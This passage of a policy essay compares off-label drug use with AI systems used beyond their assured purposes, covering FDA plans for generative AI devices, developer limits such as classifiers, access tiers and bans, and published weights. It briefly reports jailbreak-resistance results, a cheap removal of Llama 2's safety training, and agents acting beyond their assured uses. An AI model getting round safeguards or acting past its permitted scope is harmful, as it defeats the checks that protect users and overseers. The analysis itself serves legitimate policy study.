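This would measure roughly what the experiment by Weissman and colleagues measured, the share of out-of-scope requests that a system answers. A regulator could set a maximum for that share before a device went on sale, which the FDA cannot do for a drug.

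For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five options. A company could:

- test the device on past patients' data;
- run it in a live clinic with its output hidden from staff, known as *shadow deployment*;
- use trained actors as patients;
- have clinicians judge its answers in real cases;
- run a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients from the start, sometimes with randomisation.

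Not every device would need the last of these. When a question has no single correct answer, the standard might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be a delayed appointment or no care at all.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz argues that this plan has a gap because a company must decide what its device has to do before it can set a pass mark, and the FDA does not discuss how to do this for a product with varied outputs. The problem is worse for a device with a broad purpose. "Answers patients' health questions" gives a tester little basis for choosing test cases or a pass mark, whereas "adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes under a doctor's plan" suggests both.

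#### Monitoring after sale

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each major change, pay independent clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Other AI systems might do some of this monitoring, but they would need testing too.

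Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that no one predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper clearance, but its point about changing versions is sound. If a device runs on another company's model, that company may update the model without involving the device maker.

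If the reviewers recorded whether each request fell within the device's intended use, the sampled reviews could also provide an estimate of leakage, which is missing for chatbots.

There are good reasons for doubt, however. Lenz writes that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. Eisenberg's argument about incentives also applies, because a company already earning money from a device has less reason to look for bad results. The fentanyl REMS showed how little manufacturers may find when they monitor their own customers. Independent reviewers would help only if the company could not choose them freely or ignore their findings.

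#### General-purpose models inside devices

Many devices will use a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Google. The FDA suggests that these developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about a model, including its training data, known failures and safety filters. Device makers could then cite that information in their applications. Hall Render stresses that submitting it would not clear the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

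This would allow one general-purpose model to be used in several products, each assured for a narrow use. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, may be an early example. According to Innolitics, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol runs underneath. With that design, a cleverly worded question should not change the treatment rules.

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices but finds that none appears to be generative. Disagreement about this finding may come from different views on whether a device is generative when its language model only handles conversation.

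Formal policy could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance took years longer, although by 2020 the agency was already clearing some devices with pre-agreed plans for software changes.

### Decision-support software that is not a device

Current law already leaves some medical software outside the FDA's control. In 2016 Congress excluded certain clinical decision support from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the four criteria. The software must:

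1. not be for processing medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns;
2. be for displaying, analysing or printing medical information;
3. be for supporting or advising a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. be for letting the professional review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the earlier guidance added conditions that Congress had not written. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) observe in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the new version without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner promoted it as a way to encourage innovation in AI, though the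 new guidance does not mention AI.

The third criterion depends on the audience. Software that advises patients cannot meet it, so a company could sell the same answers to doctors without FDA review but might need clearance to sell them to the public. A chatbot that cannot verify who its users are has no reliable way to stay within the exemption.

The fourth criterion is also awkward to apply to language models, because a model can give a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. A doctor with enough time can still check the cited guideline or the arithmetic. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the August paper uses the same idea of independent review but does not change the guidance, and that the two frameworks do not match exactly.

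These rules do not fully cover general chatbots. A doctor who asks one for a diagnosis is not, strictly speaking, using it off-label, because the FDA has never cleared it for any use and it has no label. If its seller does not intend a medical use, the chatbot may not count as a medical device. The doctor still answers to the state board and the courts, and perhaps to a hospital policy, but no regulator has reviewed the chatbot for any medical purpose, so its developer chooses the limits on the product itself.

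### Limits that developers set

A *usage policy* is the part of a developer's terms that forbids certain uses. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Unlike the restrictions on off-label promotion, a usage policy binds the user. Compliance with this rule depends on whether a professional is involved, which OpenAI usually cannot see from the conversation. The usual penalty for a violation is losing the account.

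Developers can also train the model itself to *refuse* requests. Weissman's experiment suggests that written instructions alone may not produce refusals. A developer that wants more control can add *classifiers*, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block the exchange if either looks forbidden.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of this approach on questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificially generated attempts to get past a Claude model's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 more wrongful refusals per million harmless requests.

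Those results come from the company that built the system, and they concern a subject that few customers have a legitimate reason to ask about. Medical advice would be harder to filter, since a question about ibuprofen might come from a novelist, a nurse or a patient with failing kidneys.

#### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

When a capability is valuable to some customers but dangerous in the hands of others, a developer can offer an *access tier*, which reserves the function for customers it has checked. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with the cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra. It classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk under its own safety rules and limited the full functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

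The public version of OpenAI's Astra model refuses advanced cyber requests, though ordinary customers can use it for other work. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards for participants in a programme called Daybreak. The same model would then have different use limits for different customers, so a defender testing a company's network may get help that the public version would refuse.

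This resembles certifying prescribers under a REMS, but OpenAI has more control than a drug manufacturer. The restricted function runs through OpenAI's own service, so the company can inspect requests and withdraw access at once, while a pharmacist can do neither after dispensing a fentanyl lozenge. Approval still depends more on the customer than on each task, so a vetted security firm could use the tool on a network it has no permission to test. OpenAI also decides for itself who qualifies and whether to cut off a paying customer.

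#### Account bans

Developers ban accounts after the misuse has occurred, and a determined user may open another. They publish some figures on enforcement. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks for breaking its policies since it began public reporting in February 2024. These were organised operations, such as scams and covert influence campaigns, and the count does not include every banned account.

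A developer's count of the networks it caught is hard to interpret. A rise could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules, and the count leaves out violations that went unnoticed. To estimate leakage, a developer would have to take a random sample of all conversations, judge how many fell outside the permitted uses and publish the result.

### After a developer publishes the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Some developers publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run a private copy. These developers give up most of the control that comes from hosting the model.

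| Limit | While the developer hosts the model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Contract with the account holder | Survives only as a term of the licence, if the licence has one |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Remain until someone trains them out |
| Classifiers | Run on the developer's servers | Work only if the person running the copy installs them |
| Access tiers | Developer checks the customer first | No check on who downloads a copy |
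| Account bans | Cut off the user | No effect on a downloaded copy |

Training out a model's refusals can be cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. The model is old, but the method needs only access to the weights. A more durable limit is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This suits a narrow subject such as weapons much better than medicine, where assured uses and other uses require largely the same knowledge.

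Licence terms still have some force. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid the unlicensed practice of medicine, and Meta could sue a company that sold an AI doctor in breach of them. But Meta would first have to learn of the breach, which is difficult when the model runs on someone else's computers. Other developers release weights under licences that do not restrict use.

Publishing a model does not change the laws that bind its users. A staffing agency that downloads a model and ranks applicants with it would still become a provider under Article 25 once the high-risk duties apply. A company that builds a medical device on the same model would still need the FDA's clearance, and a doctor who relied on its advice would still answer to a licensing board. Regulators could also act against a business that hosts the model for others. But no one can recall the downloaded copies or force an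 update on them the way Tesla did with nearly all of its cars.

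## Whether the medical comparison holds for AI

A company has more control over an AI model it hosts than a drug company has over a capsule, and less control over a model whose weights it has published. Off-label use may therefore be a good guide to some AI products and a poor one to others.

The argument from medicine to AI has five premises:

1. The product can do more than its maker has assured it for.
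2. Users gain from the extra uses.
3. The seller gains from them too.
4. The law restricts what the seller says more than what the user does.
5. It is hard to observe the purpose of each use.

The conclusion is that much of the product's use will fall outside its assured uses.

The premises imply that leakage will happen, but not how much. They describe most prescription drugs fairly well, yet the share of off-label use varies greatly between drug classes.

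The spread of off-label use also seems to depend less on the seller's gain than on the user's. Eye doctors took up bevacizumab even though Genentech stood to lose money from that use. Taking away an AI company's profit from unassured uses might therefore do little to stop those uses if users value them enough.

### An imaging tool, a chatbot and a published model

The premises fit some AI products better than others:

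| Premise | Hospital imaging tool | General chatbot on a company's servers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do more than its maker assured | Somewhat: other patients, scanners and roles | Yes, by a wide margin | Yes, and users can add abilities |
| Users gain | Often | Yes | Yes |
| The seller gains | Yes, if hospitals pay by use | Yes, through subscriptions and fees | Mostly indirectly |
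| The law restricts the seller more than the user | Yes in the United States; less so in the EU once the high-risk duties apply | Mostly, though the company's terms bind the user | Mostly, though a licence may bind the user |
| Purpose is hard to observe | Partly | Partly: the company sees the words but not the reason | Yes: the developer sees nothing |

The imaging tool is closest to the medical case because it involves the same device law and the same doctors. It also has the narrowest abilities. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses tumour-classifying software as an example of single-function AI, for which regulators can often write detailed standards. But doctors can still give a narrow product to patients on whom nobody has tested it. A drug-eluting stent does only one job, and about half the patients in the two registry studies received one outside its label.

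Software could prevent some of this, for instance by refusing a child's scan if the image file records the patient's age. A change in how doctors rely on the software would be harder for it to detect. Suppose the FDA clears a tool to move suspected strokes to the front of a radiologist's queue, and a busy doctor begins to assume that unflagged scans are normal. The tool receives the same scans and produces the same output as before, so its records would show no leakage, even though nobody has assured it for ruling out strokes.

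Many people ask chatbots for medical help. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure of about 230 million people a week discussing health with ChatGPT, and surveys in which about one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. OpenAI's weekly figure has the same limits as its daily figure of more than 40 million.

A chatbot company has good legal reason not to claim a medical purpose. Under EU device law, a chatbot is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for medical use with individual patients. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that such intent would be difficult or impossible to prove for ChatGPT, and notes that general chatbots often carry disclaimers that they are not medical software. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) points out that a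 company that adapts a general model for a medical purpose may have to meet device rules for the model's entire development. The original training probably did not follow those rules. A chatbot company that claims no medical purpose is in much the same position as a drug maker that knows about off-label use and says nothing about it.

The premise about the seller's profit is weakest for models with published weights. A developer that gives its model away earns little directly from new uses, so, like a generic drug company, it has little reason to test them. In other respects, the medical comparison understates the problem. A patient who takes gabapentin off-label still gets the drug the FDA approved. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes a regulator that is fully informed about an original model but never sees the modified version that people use.

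### Seeing, blocking and withdrawing

A drug company usually learns about off-label use from sales figures and surveys, long after patients have taken the drug. A company that hosts an AI model can inspect a request before answering it and can switch off one function for everyone on the same day. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends compelling developers, businesses that deploy their models, and hosting platforms to restrict, suspend or retire a model if it causes harm or people misuse it.

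These advantages help only if a company chooses to use them, and the makers of fast-acting fentanyl barely used their power to cut off doctors. AI companies do block some medical requests, though not only to protect patients. *Directional AI Advice* describes such safeguards as substitutes for regulation that reflect the developer's own objectives. It reports that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. A company might therefore block requests that could embarrass it and allow riskier ones that bring in customers.

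Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A company has to inspect every request to block unassured uses, including questions about addiction, abortion and suicidal thoughts. Some people will stop asking these questions if they think a stranger might read the conversation. An automatic filter reduces the number of human readers, but someone still has to check a sample of its decisions.

Measuring leakage requires much less intrusion than preventing it. If true leakage is 20%, a random sample of about 1,500 conversations is enough to estimate it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence:

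1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,537

That is a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's traffic, and the company could remove names before anyone read the sample. But the sample would be useless for finding rare dangers, because it would probably contain no examples of a dangerous use that occurred in one conversation in 10,000.

Blocking also prevents valuable uses. Imagine a system that receives a million requests, of which 20% are outside its assured uses. A filter stops 90% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It blocks 188,000 requests in total, and the share of unassured requests among those that get through falls from 20% to about 2.5%. Suppose the system would have answered 95% of the 180,000 blocked unassured requests well, and all of the 8,000 blocked assured ones. The filter has prevented 9,000 bad answers and 179,000 good ones. It does more good than harm only if the average bad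 answer hurts people at least about 20 times as much as the average good answer helps them.

That is plausible for changing an insulin dose but not for explaining an abbreviation on a blood test. A filter aimed at dangerous requests would therefore be easier to justify than one aimed at everything unassured. Strict blocking would also prevent discoveries like the one doctors made with propranolol. A developer could reduce that loss by allowing a blocked use in a limited trial and unblocking it if the results are good. This would restore the incentive to gather evidence, because the developer could not earn money from the use until it had tested it.

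Some users will go elsewhere, much as some prescribing seems to have moved to unpromoted drugs when hospitals restricted sales visits. Someone whose chatbot refuses a medical question can try another chatbot or download a model that nobody monitors. Withdrawing a system completely also cuts off people who were using it within its limits, much as barring Pfizer from Medicare would have cut off patients who were taking its drugs for approved uses.

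### No prescriber, fast spread, blurred edges and independent action

A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no prescriber or pharmacist between them and the product. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval depends on institutions that developed alongside the FDA, including licensed prescribers and the courts that hear injury claims, and that the equivalents for AI are at an early stage. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls doctors and insurers a "second line of defense", because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a product they think unhelpful. Gabapentin prescriptions fell sharply after Florida required prior authorisation, which supports this view of insurers.

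The evidence on doctors is less encouraging, since they wrote the off-label prescriptions, often without knowing which uses the FDA had approved. Doctors probably help mainly by reducing the harm from each off-label use, because they can examine the patient and stop the drug if there is a bad reaction. In the formula for the overall rate of harm, this lowers the rate of harm outside the label but not leakage. A general chatbot, used without such supervision, could therefore do more harm than a drug with the same leakage. Coglianese and Crum make a similar point about legal work, where an accomplished lawyer should notice when a model invents a court case but a prisoner representing himself probably won't.

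In some uses, the person affected by AI does not choose it. The AI Now Institute stresses that employers, banks and police forces often use AI on people who may not know about it. A job applicant may never learn that software ranked them, whereas a patient knows they are taking a pill and can usually stop.

New uses of AI can also spread faster than new uses of drugs. Off-label use of a new drug can grow quickly, but each patient still needs a prescription. A chatbot user can post a useful prompt online, and thousands of others can copy it the same day.

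A software company can send out a correction quickly, as Tesla did in its recall. In a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggests that rules for AI may be more reversible than rules in other fields, and so easier to experiment with. But a quick correction helps only after someone notices the harm. Regulators can combine reports from thousands of patients because the patients all took the same drug. Carpenter and Ezell warn that this is harder when people are using many modified versions of a model.

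Even a careful user may not know where an AI system's purpose ends. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a restaurant that uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill someone. A customer could move from ordering noodles to asking whether the sauce contains peanuts without noticing that the purpose had changed.

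Drug labels also leave some uses unclear, and doctors and pharmacists can disagree sharply about what is off-label. But they have a written label to refer to when they disagree, and a restaurant can write a similar one for its ordering system. The restaurant could also have the system answer allergen questions from a list the kitchen has checked, or pass them to staff.

AI agents raise a problem that drugs do not, because an agent can take actions such as ordering a blood test or emailing a patient. A doctor might make one request within an agent's assured uses, and the agent might then take several actions outside them. Counting leakage by request would miss those actions. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) argues that oversight has to cover the actions people delegate to an agent, including which tools it may use, which steps need approval, what records it keeps and who is accountable for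 harm.

An AI agent's actions are in one respect easier to control than its advice, because an agent without access to the prescribing system cannot issue a prescription, whatever the user's purpose. This protection is much weaker if the agent has a web browser or another general-purpose tool.

### What an approval system for AI would approve

The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, called indications. People who want an "FDA for AI" disagree about whether a regulator should approve the underlying model, the finished application or both.

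The AI Now Institute favours focusing on the application, because someone can test whether it works for its stated purpose. Nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might cause, and its makers claim few specific benefits that a tester could check. The institute gathered experts on drugs, law and computing to discuss whether the United States needs an FDA for AI, and many answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." It did not seek a consensus, so their answers represent a range of informed opinion rather than a finding.

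Drawing on interviews with 20 experts, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends one approval for a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, since its faults can spread to every product built on it, and another for high-risk applications. The institute acknowledges that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts and that medical devices "are not general purpose". It also warns that the cost of compliance could favour large companies.

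Approving applications is closer to what a developer of a narrowly assured system would do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) supports this approach. It argues that general-purpose systems have no common purpose for a regulator to target, so rules for them tend to be broad but shallow. But neither kind of approval, on its own, would stop a hospital from using an approved application for something else.

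Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful that approval could work yet. It requires a regulator to identify the product and its maker, measure the risks, check whether the maker has tested the product, and detect people who avoid the rules. They think frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general models, may not meet these conditions now, though it could in future. Their greatest concerns are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. The lack of indicators matters much less for a tool that reads mammograms, because researchers can count the cancers it misses.

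The FDA has trouble getting evidence once a product is on sale. A study of drugs approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Any plan to release AI systems early and test them properly afterwards could run into the same problem.

Coglianese and Crum prefer *management-based regulation*, in which a company must write, follow and update a plan for finding and controlling its product's risks. Outside auditors or officials check the plan and how the company carries it out. Coglianese and Crum argue that regulators cannot write detailed rules for uses they cannot foresee, and that companies can better see how people use their products. Fixed performance standards could still work where a general-purpose model has one well-defined job, such as checking legal citations.

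Companies have better information, but Coglianese and Crum accept that companies also need the right incentives, which the fentanyl makers lacked. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on how independent the auditors are and whether they can see the usage records directly.

Medical lawyers disagree about how new the problem is. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue that a process that begins with a fixed intended use and then looks for risks does not suit medical language models. They propose that a company first consider the tasks people could reasonably be expected to give the model, and the risks of those tasks, and then define the intended use accordingly. The Oxford Internet Institute's *LLMs in medicine require new forms of risk management* explains that companies could do this within existing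 EU device law.

Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, reply that medicine has long dealt with products that can do more than their makers intend, and they cite off-label use and niche-busters as precedents. They accept that language models have a wider range of abilities and that open-ended conversation makes the intended use less clear. But they doubt that anyone could separate foreseeable uses from the rest in a principled way, and they think that trying to cover so many uses in advance could make regulation unworkable. They would rely more on monitoring, often by the health systems that use the models, and would avoid giving companies even more power over the process.

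Smith and Price are right that the gap is familiar, but the off-label record shows that a familiar problem can remain unsolved. The proposal from Onitiu and colleagues would probably reveal more dangers before release, but it would also remove much of the saving from narrow assurance, because developers would have to examine every foreseeable use instead of only a few.

### Four predictions

If the medical comparison holds, the following should be true of AI systems. The thresholds are judgments based mainly on the medical record, because nobody yet publishes the usage data needed to test them.

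1. **Written limits will leak.** For AI devices cleared for a stated use but with no technical check on it, at least 20% of use will fall outside the clearance within two years of a hospital adopting them. This is about the low end of the range for American outpatient prescriptions. An audit of device and patient records at a random sample of hospitals would refute the prediction if it found an average clearly below 20%.

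2. **Blocking will work much better than warning.** Suppose a company randomly assigns accounts on the same hosted system to a written warning or a filter that blocks unassured requests. The filter will reduce leakage by at least twice as much as the warning. Similar reductions in the two groups would refute this.

3. **Some blocked use will move elsewhere.** When a major chatbot blocks a popular use, at least a quarter of the lost requests will reappear on other systems within three months. Researchers could test this with volunteers who agree to share their activity across several services. The prediction is wrong if total use falls by nearly as much as use of the chatbot that introduced the block.

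4. **Companies will test the uses they cannot otherwise sell.** Developers that have to lock a function until they have assured it will seek assurance for new uses more often than developers that can earn money from those uses straight away. A comparison would need products with similar markets and testing costs. If the two groups sought assurance equally often, the economic argument from off-label drugs would be a poor guide to AI companies.
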